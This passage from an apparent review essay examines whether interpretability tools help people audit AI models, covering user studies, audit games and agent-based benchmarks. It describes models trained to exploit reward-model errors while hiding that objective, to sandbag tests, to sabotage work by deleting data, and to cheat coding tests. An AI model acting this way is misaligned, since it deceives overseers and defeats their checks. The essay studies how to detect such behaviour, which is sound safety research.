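Average ratings of fear rose from 0.85 in the unsteered text to 4.80 at the highest strength, and ratings of disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86. Ratings of joy, anger and sadness rose less, and ratings of surprise didn't rise. Above a strength of about 0.15, the texts became harder to understand. This is good evidence that readers notice the steering, because the same people rated steered and unsteered texts. But they didn't control the model or use it for a task. The experiment also didn't include texts from a model that was only told to sound frightened, so it doesn't show whether steering has any advantage over prompting.

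Steering towards anger also made the texts seem more disgusted and sad, and readers' ratings showed more of this overlap between emotions than an automatic classifier's did. Readers also disagreed with each other. For the five emotions that responded to steering, the reliability of a single reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect, while the reliability of ten readers' average ratings was between 0.71 and 0.87. A person who moves a slider and judges the effect from one text is relying on a single reader's judgment, and will often misjudge the effect.

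### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program has learned

The chess study by Schut and colleagues that Bau recommends did measure performance. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 10*, describe the method. The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate chess positions with a strategic concept from positions without it. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from example positions, reasoning that people probably couldn't learn a concept that even this system couldn't. They also discarded concepts that were already common in human games. One remaining concept involved quiet moves that provoke a long-term weakness in the opponent's position.

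Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied those positions, and took a second test that required them to apply the concepts to new positions. All four improved, which is striking because they were among the people least likely to learn anything from an easy lesson.

It is less clear that the concepts caused the grandmasters' improvement. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from seeing strong moves of any kind. Bau Lab also describes a study by Shin and colleagues of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, although nobody had extracted concepts from its activations for them. That evidence is observational, but it suggests that the right comparison group would be grandmasters who spend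 the same time studying AlphaZero's best games.

Chess also makes the evaluation unusually easy. AlphaZero plays better than any human, so it makes sense to teach people to think more like it. But an overseer often needs to find out where a model is wrong, and can't treat the model's choices as the correct answers.

### Which studies measured oversight

In an oversight task, someone has to find a fault in a model or predict its behaviour, and the researchers can check the answer. None of these studies compared people's performance on such a task with and without an internals-based tool. Labarta and colleagues came closest. They used known faults and recorded who identified them, but every participant had the tool. Chen and colleagues saw people discover real biases, but did not set this as a task or measure what participants would have found in an ordinary chat. In Karny and colleagues' study,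 participants made predictions before they saw the display, and the researchers never compared those predictions with the chatbots' behaviour. Audit games can supply both the task and a comparison group.

The studies that randomised people between tools recruited non-experts, while those that recruited specialists had no comparison group. Nearly all the researchers were testing their own tool or method, which might have tempted them to choose an easy comparison. Lincroft and colleagues, however, chose a hard comparison and reported that their tool scored lower.

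| Study | Design | Sample | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karny and colleagues | Randomised; trait chart or definitions only | 80 members of the public | Trust, prompts written, confidence in predicting behaviour | Trust higher afterwards, but no significant difference in its change; no detectable effect on prompts or confidence |
| Lincroft and colleagues | Randomised; PatchLens or Transformer Explainer | 61 non-experts | Knowledge of text generation, own prompts | 7.44 against 8.66 of 13, inconclusive; 21 of 32 against 1 of 29 wrote a prompt from scratch |
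| Diallo and colleagues | Same people rated steered and unsteered texts | 190 readers | Perceived emotion, comprehensibility | Five of six emotions rose; strong steering made texts harder to understand |
| Chen and colleagues | Same people used three versions of a chatbot | 19, mostly students or researchers | Willingness to use, trust, comments | Preferred the dashboard; nearly half noticed biases |
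| Labarta and colleagues | Ranked features, then steering; no comparison group | 8 researchers and engineers | Faults identified and corrected, reasoning | All corrected both faults |
| *ConceptViz* | Trial of one tool; no comparison group | 12 computer science students | Ratings, interviews | Average ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 |
| Schut and colleagues, as described by Bau Lab | Test before and after study; no comparison group | 4 grandmasters | Success on new chess positions | All four improved |

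## Audits by human teams and by AI agents

In a few audit games, human teams have looked for behaviours that the organisers had planted. Researchers have since mostly used AI agents instead, which makes large controlled comparisons easy but leaves out the people the tools are supposed to help.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They planted a behaviour in it based on a weakness in how developers train chatbots. During training, a second model called a *reward model* imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

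The organisers invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that all 52 errors were real and then trained it to exploit 47 of them, after which it also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that the model had been taught that reward models score them highly, so the organisers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to disclose this objective.

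Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing how the organisers had trained it. After this open-ended investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and any other bad behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, and list all the behaviours that resulted.

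Three of the four teams succeeded. Their tactics included chatting with the model and asking it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also forced it to begin an answer with the opening of a private note about what not to mention, and it sometimes continued by mentioning reward models. Some teams used SAEs. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the very small part of the training data that described the errors. A team could then read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew on the subject. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

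The best-performing team needed only one researcher working for 90 minutes with an SAE. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched through the features it activated. One feature was most active on training documents about reward models' errors, which led the team to the answer.

### Why the game did not test the tools

Anthropic's researchers were at first astonished by how well the SAE had worked. They then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Given the same sentence as a query, it found the crucial documents equally well, so the team could have made its discovery without looking inside the model.

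SAEs did better on a different problem. When the researchers used a chocolate omelette recipe to search the training data, they found only more recipes. But the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to include chocolate. This is good evidence that an SAE can expose something that a data search misses, but weaker evidence that an auditor would find it, because the researchers already knew the answer.

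The game can't settle that question either, because it had only four teams. If access to the training data made no difference and one team failed for an unrelated reason, such as inexperience, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without the data. Anthropic itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared.

More teams would not have solved the problem, because the organisers gave teams different levels of access to the model and its training data. If a team with more access to both did better, either could be the reason. The two kinds of access also worked together, since the winning feature could be recognised mainly by the training documents that activated it. To measure what the SAE added, the organisers would have had to give every team the same data and chat access, and randomly choose which teams also got the SAE.

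The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports a similar game, in which one internal team tried to identify which of five models another team had trained to underperform on tests. Methods based on inputs and outputs had very little success. Probes did somewhat better until decoy behaviours caused false alarms and made the auditors less confident in them. The same team tried all ten methods, so the game compared the methods with each other but did not compare auditors who had them with auditors who didn't.

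### One auditor and five models

A more recent audit allows a rough comparison between an AI agent and a person who has read the agent's work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the checks that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it, and added two benign models for comparison. Petri, an automated agent that puts a model through many simulated situations, generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, a co-author who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were the saboteurs.

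Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the benign models. Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. The agent had also produced incriminating transcripts for the other two and flagged nearly all of them individually, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

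Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly only one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But there was only one auditor, who had unusual experience, and nobody audited the models without Petri. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that Petri would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the benign models had behaved as well as a released one. The audit relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, so it provides no evidence about tools that examine model internals.

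### Replacing the auditors

Human audit games need skilled auditors, and each team can play a given game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself and can use tools. Organisers can restart it with no memory of earlier attempts, so it can play the same game as often as they like, both with and without a particular tool.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, one more effective than the other. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models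 to audit.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It chatted with the target, used any tools it had, and stopped after writing 25,000 tokens. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000.

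| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are text completion, user sampling and prefilling, none of which uses the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as a chatbot. In user sampling, it writes the user's message. In prefilling, the auditor chooses the first words of the model's answer. In the batch versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. When the agent had to write each prompt itself, these techniques gave it no advantage over ordinary chat.

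The five internals-based tools were the logit lens, SAEs, two kinds of steering, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their results depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on those trained on documents, and left it at about 34 per cent on those trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

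These gains and losses roughly cancel out, but the average includes honesty steering, which did much worse than ordinary chat. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about 3 points better than chat, a small gain and far below that of the batch tools. The hardest targets were models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On those, no tool, including the batch tools, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

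For one behaviour, an unusual scepticism about regulating AI, the apparent value of SAEs depends heavily on the comparison condition. On one version of the model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, an uplift of 44 percentage points, because features about AI governance led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 of 16 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with either batch prefilling or batch text completion. A study that compared SAEs only with ordinary chat would have missed that they did much worse than these other methods.

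### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test gave the agent little help. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three reasons for it.

Agents often underused helpful tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion one prompt at a time, the agent never tried it. Agents also followed false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many test messages as agents with only chat. Half of the agents that read the summaries used those messages on ideas from Petri that chat-only agents almost never raised.

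The third reason is that clues are harder to recognise when you don't know the answer. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is an excellent clue in hindsight. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

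Human auditors might have the same trouble, but the gap could be much larger or smaller for them. A person may notice an odd feature in a list more quickly, but will tire of reading lists sooner. The agent also had less freedom than the researcher who won the 2025 game in 90 minutes. Its SAE tool returned a fixed set of features from 50 prompts chosen by the organisers, whereas her team could write its own prompts and search the results. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues say they designed the agent to work as a thoughtful human investigator would, but they did not check this by giving people the same audits.

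### Descriptions of activations in plain words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) should be easier for a person to use than a list of features, because its output is ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models. The first turns an activation h into a written description z, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training both models minimises

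‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the second model. A description that leaves out too much gives a poor reconstruction, so the first model learns to include what matters for rebuilding the activation. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be true or readable. The researchers keep it readable mainly by first training the models on short texts by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a passage.

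Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on the model from the 2025 game, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited errors in reward models. Agents that had an NLA but no training data succeeded only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents with neither succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA therefore raised the success rate by at least 9 percentage points without training data, the condition in which the human team had failed.

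NLAs also helped agents that could search the complete training data, but not agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the documents about reward models. A plain search for "reward model" found those documents almost immediately, and the NLA was little more than a distraction. SAEs did not reliably help in any version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with agents in which Bricken and colleagues succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data but failed with one trained on data that lacked the planted documents. The earlier success may therefore have depended a lot on the SAE leading agents to those documents.

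The researchers trained the NLA on activations from the layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward models' errors. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and NLAs trained on a later layer produced no references to reward models. The choice of layer doesn't explain why the NLA did better than the SAE, because the SAE used the same layer.

People do use NLAs in real investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from very little evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. It is an impressive case study of researchers as users, because nobody had planted the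 fault and the researchers could confirm its cause.

They also knew how to read the descriptions, which often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. A newcomer might well believe a false claim that is specific and fluent, and the agent experiments don't measure how often that would happen.

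Other tests suggest that the benefit depends on how capable the auditor is. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, identify facts about a text's author, such as their age group or native language. It was usually more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it had only the text, so an auditor that capable has less to gain from the descriptions.

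### Behaviour that nobody planted

Training a behaviour into a model may leave unusually clear traces in its activations, so tools could do better in audit games than in ordinary use. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. In 26 of 30 attempts, it claimed that a function called with 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

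The researchers collected many such experiments and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict their results. Claude read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would alter the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after another AI model had spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool.

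The agent changed its answers in response to the tools, but the changes for the better and for the worse cancelled out. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that one caused the other. When a change to the prompt did affect the behaviour, the NLA's output included the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. A human reading the same outputs would lack this information too. However, the test excluded steering and patching, the methods best suited to finding causes, because an agent allowed to intervene could have come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

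### Models that explain themselves, truthfully or not

Tools that examine a model's internals matter most when the model's own explanation of its decisions is missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) varied this explanation across 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, trained to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. For instance, a model might decide whether to buy a car based on a description of it. The description listed ten items, such as brand, colour and horsepower, but only one to four of them affected the decision. Some models also learned to give their true rule as the reason for a decision, some learned to give a false one, and the rest learned only to decide.

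An agent saw ten descriptions with the model's decisions, worked out a rule and used it to predict the model's other decisions. GPT-5.1 proposed the rule and GPT-4.1 applied it. The agent had either the ten examples alone or the examples plus one other source of information. These are the percentages of correct predictions, each with a margin of error of about 2 points:

| Information in addition to ten examples | Model gives no reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
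|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model gave true reasons, reading them worked best. When it gave false reasons or none, two gradient-based methods, gradients and relevance patching, gained about 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how strongly a small change in one part of the input would change the decision, and relevance patching is a refinement of the same idea. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any of the three situations.

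Zhong and colleagues also give an upper limit on what any tool can add. Let Y be the decision to predict and W the tool's output. Let I be the amount of information that W provides about Y beyond the examples, the model's stated reasons and the new input. The greatest possible gain in accuracy then satisfies

gain ≤ √(I / 2)

with I measured in nats, a unit of information. If I is 0.02, for example, the gain can be at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If I is zero, a perfect reasoner gains nothing.

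The researchers then checked whether the tools' outputs distinguished the items that mattered from those that did not. Gradient scores did this well, but SAE scores did no better than chance. In the tool-to-agent gap, the agent missed evidence that was in the tool's output. Here the SAE output apparently contained almost no useful evidence, so replacing the agent with a person would probably not help. However, the models were small, and the agents could not choose test inputs, as any competent auditor would.

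### Simulated people

A tool may help a real user even if it adds no information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction is worthless to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such an explanation can help only users who can't extract everything relevant by themselves. Its value therefore depends on the user's limitations, which differ between language models and people.

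Guo and colleagues distinguish an explanation's potential from its *behavioural value*. Its potential is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information, minus the score of one who knows only how common each answer is. Its behavioural value is how much it changes the average score of real people. This is the same quantity as uplift, and measuring it requires a controlled user study.

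When the researchers applied these ideas to mechanistic interpretability, however, they used simulated people. They trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. They then prompted Qwen3-14B to act as the human judge and decide which kind of model it was looking at, using one to five SAE features. Three features contained nearly all the information needed to decide, but showing three raised the simulated judges' accuracy by only 2 points, and showing five raised it by 4 (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 5).

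The researchers conclude that users need more help, such as training, to extract what the features contain. That may be true of Qwen3-14B, but they did not give the task to any people. They also reanalyzed an earlier study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced an AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 points, compared with 7 points for highlighting random words. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so they must have affected the participants in some other way, perhaps by making them read more carefully. A language model acting as a participant might not react the same way.

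### Whether agents can stand in for people

If AI agents will do the auditing, the right thing to measure is how much a tool helps them. They already do a large part of it, as Petri did in the saboteur audit. Giving a tool to an auditing agent is then an application-grounded test in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, because the agent is the real user doing the real task. Testing with agents is also cheaper than testing with people. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try 78 ways of improving their investigator in about 26 hours, for around $600. Wages for a single study with professional auditors could easily be dozens of times higher.

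Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had no knowledge of the 2025 paper. Later models may have been trained on descriptions of the chocolate behaviour, so organisers will have to keep planting new ones. Results for one agent may also not hold for the next, since a more capable agent might close the tool-to-agent gap or need the tool less.

The reason to test people is that they still decide whether to release a model. Someone at the company or a regulator has to judge whether a fault an agent reports is real and whether a clean report means the model is safe. Agent uplift doesn't measure how well people make these judgments. In the saboteur audit, a manager who read only Petri's summaries would have had no clear warning about two of the three saboteurs. An NLA may raise an agent's success rate but also fill its reports with convincing false details,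 which might make the manager's decisions worse.

The agents may also need checking. Treutlein and colleagues ran their audit partly because Anthropic uses existing Claude models to assess the alignment of new ones, and a misaligned model could undermine that work. To guard against this, people need a way to check an agent's conclusions without trusting the agent. An internals-based tool might provide one, but only if people can use it.

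Tests with agents are still useful for choosing which tools to test with people. If a tool's output contains no relevant information, as seems to have been the case for SAEs in *Pando*, there is little point in recruiting anyone. If the information is there but the agent misses it, people could do better or worse, and only a study with people can show which. A tool that helps agents also may not help people, because an agent can read thousands of descriptions that no human auditor would have time for.

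A direct test of how well agents represent people would give both the same tool and the same audits, with a comparison group for each. None of these audits did that. Those of the 2025 model come closest, since both human teams and agents investigated it, but the two had different tools, data and standards of success. The one human team without training data failed. Agents without training data or an NLA succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, so the human team's failure would be unsurprising even if people were several times better than agents.

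## The objection that the tools are too immature to test on users

A researcher can agree that interpretability tools should eventually be tested on users and still think it is too early, for any of four reasons. A disappointing result might end work on a method that would later have succeeded. The tools may change faster than anyone can study them. Untrained participants may struggle so much with the interface that the study doesn't test the method behind it. If a tool describes the model wrongly, helping people to use it could be pointless or even harmful.

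### A null result that comes too early

The fullest statement of the first worry comes from research on interfaces. *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)* (Greenberg and Buxton, 2008) distinguishes a sketch, a rough version of an idea that its designers expect to change, from a prototype, which approximates the finished product. Researchers who test a sketch as if it were a prototype will find plenty of faults and may abandon the idea, especially if they compare it with an established technique that others have spent years refining. Standard usability tests make this worse because they mostly look for faults, which are easier to measure than benefits.

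Greenberg and Buxton give historical examples. In 1901 Marconi needed balloons to lift the antenna for his transatlantic radio test, and he heard only three faint clicks, which many scientists attributed to atmospheric noise. Sketchpad, Ivan Sutherland's influential 1963 drawing program, had complicated controls and a poor display. Nobody tested it on users, and it would probably have done badly in such a test. Testing an early system might also have involved the wrong tasks. Douglas Engelbart designed his 1968 system, which shaped modern graphical interfaces, for highly trained office workers and did not foresee how everyone else would use his ideas.

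Some interpretability researchers have similar fears about their field as a whole. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end and that reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. He worries that he could do damage by steering people away from a subject that turns out to matter. Orgad and colleagues think it would be premature to discount actionable interpretability, because the models it studies have existed in their current form for only about five years. But neither point is an argument against user studies, and Orgad and colleagues want more of them.

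The historical examples are all inventions that succeeded. They make it plausible that an early test can mislead, but estimating how often this happens would also require counting the bad ideas that an early test would have stopped. Feature visualisation may have been tested too late, since researchers relied on it for years before an experiment found that ordinary photographs worked better.

Greenberg and Buxton were also writing about a field in which they feared researchers were testing out of habit. Almost every paper accepted at its main conference included some evaluation, and about 70 per cent of the evaluations were quantitative experiments. Testing out of habit is a much smaller danger in explainable AI, where perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of papers include any study with people.

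### How far a null result should move beliefs

Whether an early null result would unfairly discredit a tool depends largely on the study's statistical power. Suppose researchers study 200 tools, of which 100 give an uplift of 20 percentage points and 100 give none, and that a study of a useless tool produces a false positive 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose 100 useful tools and 100 useless ones are each tested in a study with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate. On average, 80 of the useful tools and 5 of the useless ones will get a positive result, so a tool with a positive result has a 94 per cent chance (80/85) of being useful. The other 20 useful tools and 95 useless ones will get a null result, so a tool with a null result still has a 17 per cent chance (20/115) of being useful.

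With 30 per cent power, the positive results come from 30 useful tools and 5 useless ones, and the null results from 70 useful tools and 95 useless ones. A positive result raises the probability that a tool is useful to 86 per cent, and a null result lowers it only to 42 per cent. In the invented hiring audit, a study with about 25 auditors in each group would have roughly this much power.

People who start with a different probability p can use the general formula:

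P(useful | null result) = p(1 − power) / [p(1 − power) + (1 − p)(1 − 0.05)]

| Probability before the study | Power | After a positive result | After a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| 20% | 30% | 60% | 16% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| 50% | 30% | 86% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% | 98% | 46% |
| 80% | 30% | 96% | 75% |

Someone who is 80 per cent confident in a tool should still be 75 per cent confident after a small study finds no effect. About five independent null results at 30 per cent power would lower confidence as much as one at 80 per cent power.

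The calculation allows only for an uplift of 20 points or none at all, so it leaves out tools with a smaller but still worthwhile effect. It also applies only to the tested version, and the result becomes less relevant the more the makers change the tool afterwards.

A null result from a small study is therefore a threat mainly if funders and reviewers misread it as proof that the tool doesn't work, which they may well do. Researchers can make this less likely by reporting what effects the study could have detected. Lincroft and colleagues did this for their inconclusive comparison of PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, and made it a rule not to describe any result as showing no difference. But a null result from a large study should count against the tool, because one reason to run the study is to find out whether the tool works.

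An interpretability tool does not have to outperform black-box alternatives in its first comparison. Sharkey and colleagues point out that if it performs about as well, further progress could soon put it ahead. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* worried that unless researchers test their methods soon, or find some other measure of progress, they won't know whether the field is on a good path.

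Early positive results can mislead too. Greenberg and Buxton think that researchers often set up comparisons that favour their new technique, sometimes without realising it, and so show only that it can do better at least once. If a team tests a useless tool in five independent set-ups and reports the best result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to 23 per cent.

A user study could also measure the wrong thing. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles from Anthropic, warns that researchers in young fields don't yet know which summary statistics to use and can easily be misled by numbers. This is a good reason to observe what participants do as well as count their correct answers. An auditor who fails to find the planted bias with an SAE viewer might still discover something the viewer's makers had not thought of.

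### Tools that change before the study ends

Nobody seems to have argued in print that interpretability tools change too fast for user studies, but the pace of the research makes the argument easy to reconstruct. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a series of methods for reading a model's activations. The logit lens dates from 2020. The tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer, and Patchscopes has a language model put an activation into words. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, estimates how an activation will influence the model's later outputs. A better method could easily appear while a team was still planning or running a study of an earlier one. Lincroft and colleagues recruited for their workshop and their pilot from different cohorts of the same summer school, so their project probably took a year or more,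 even though the final sessions were short.

New methods don't always replace old ones, though. Lincroft and colleagues knew about the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens but chose the original logit lens. The newer methods have to be fitted separately to each model, and they add a step to explain to beginners. Some findings should also carry over between methods. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of tokens at each layer, as the logit lens does, so a study of whether people can read a grid of these tokens would be relevant to both. A study of how often the tokens lead people to the right answer would have to be repeated for each method.

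Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest collecting findings in a table that would stay useful after individual methods are replaced. Each row would be a real task, each column a method, and each cell would record how well the method worked for the task. Researchers could then analyse the table, much as a film service analyses its customers' ratings, to predict which methods would suit a new task. They might learn, for example, that tasks with little time for reading explanations require similar methods, whether the user is a doctor at a bedside or a moderator checking a post. Every cell requires its own experiment, so a large table would be very expensive.

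Sharing tasks would be an easier start. Researchers can use the 56 models with planted behaviours in *AuditBench* to test future tools, provided that participants don't already know which behaviours were planted. A large experiment still makes little sense for a tool whose makers change its output every few weeks, and a few informal sessions with users would help them more.

### Testing the interface instead of the method

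Barez and colleagues warn that participants' expertise can confound human studies. Greenberg and Buxton argue that an immature technology's interface problems can hide its promise. They distinguish how easy a product is to use from how useful it is. Many early websites, such as those for airline reservations, were very hard to use, but people used them heavily anyway.

In the PatchLens pilot, for example, a bug made the output misleading when participants left a space at the end of a prompt, and two of the ten lost confidence in the tool. In an experiment that measured only success rates, that bug would have counted against the logit lens itself. About a third of the participants who used the final version still mentioned trouble with the controls.

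This is a reason to run small studies early, because they are good at finding such faults. If a fault affects 30 per cent of users, the chance that at least one of ten participants will run into it is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Ten people are far too few to measure uplift, but they will probably reveal most of the common problems. Lincroft and colleagues used their pilot to find such problems, then fixed the bug, explained a control that had confused people and built a walkthrough into the tool. They rejected a request for a less crowded grid because it would have hidden how the model's predictions change from layer to layer.

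Their earlier workshop had influenced the design even more. Its 13 participants used only the logit lens, and several wanted a way to test whether the model used the information it showed them, which is why PatchLens includes activation patching. Ten also had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual way of displaying logit-lens results, so the team looked for a display that connected the tokens more clearly to the model's layers.

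A larger experiment can separate the effect of the method from that of the interface by giving both groups the same interface. In the hiring audit, one group's viewer could show the real SAE features, while the other's showed random directions in the activations, labeled in the same way. Barez and colleagues already recommend random directions as a baseline for interpretability methods. Both groups would face the same interface problems, so a difference in success would have to come from what the viewer showed. A short test beforehand could check that participants knew how to operate the viewer, since otherwise both groups might fail because they couldn't use it.

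A tool meant for the public should still be tested on ordinary users. If they can't understand a dashboard of a chatbot's features, the dashboard doesn't help them, however good the method behind it is. For a research tool such as a patching library, immaturity is a good reason not to recruit beginners, but the makers can still recruit trained people from outside their team.

### Tools that may misdescribe the model

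*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, says a key challenge is distinguishing explanations that reflect a model's computations from stories that people have imposed on it. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often show that an explanation is informative to people but pay less attention to whether it is faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations. Sharkey and colleagues warn against giving false assurance about AI safety.

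The argument that researchers should make their tools faithful before testing them on users is also partly a reconstruction. It would be a natural conclusion from these three surveys, but none of them states it. Barez and colleagues instead recommend evaluating faithfulness together with usefulness to people, and reporting both.

The worry is most serious for tools that describe activations in fluent prose. According to Barez and colleagues, a model trained to do this may infer the original text and then generate a plausible explanation from it. They cite recent studies that found such failures severe and widespread. An auditor could easily mistake that explanation for a description of what the model under study was computing.

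Users may not notice that a tool is immature. When Lincroft and colleagues asked their workshop participants what they thought of interpretability techniques, several had no opinion or said that they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the facilitators, not because of anything in its output.

A bad tool causes harm when people rely on it for real decisions. In an audit game, a wrong answer hurts nobody, and the organisers can measure how often the tool misleads people. They could include cases where they know the tool's description is false and count how many participants believe it. The objection would fully apply to a study that only asked participants whether they found the descriptions convincing.

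Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. The Jacobian lens, for example, is most informative in the middle layers, from roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tool could show users only those layers. Barez and colleagues also give a measure of how far a behaviour depends on a particular component:

necessity = 1 − (strength of the behaviour without the component / its normal strength)

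Suppose the hiring model normally takes 10 points off an applicant's score for a career break, but only 3 points when researchers switch off the "career break" feature. The feature's necessity is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. An auditor could correctly conclude that the feature is an important cause of the bias, but not that it is the only cause. A user study could test whether people understand this limit. Researchers should still do the faithfulness checks first, because they are much cheaper than user studies.

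### From trained experts to outsiders

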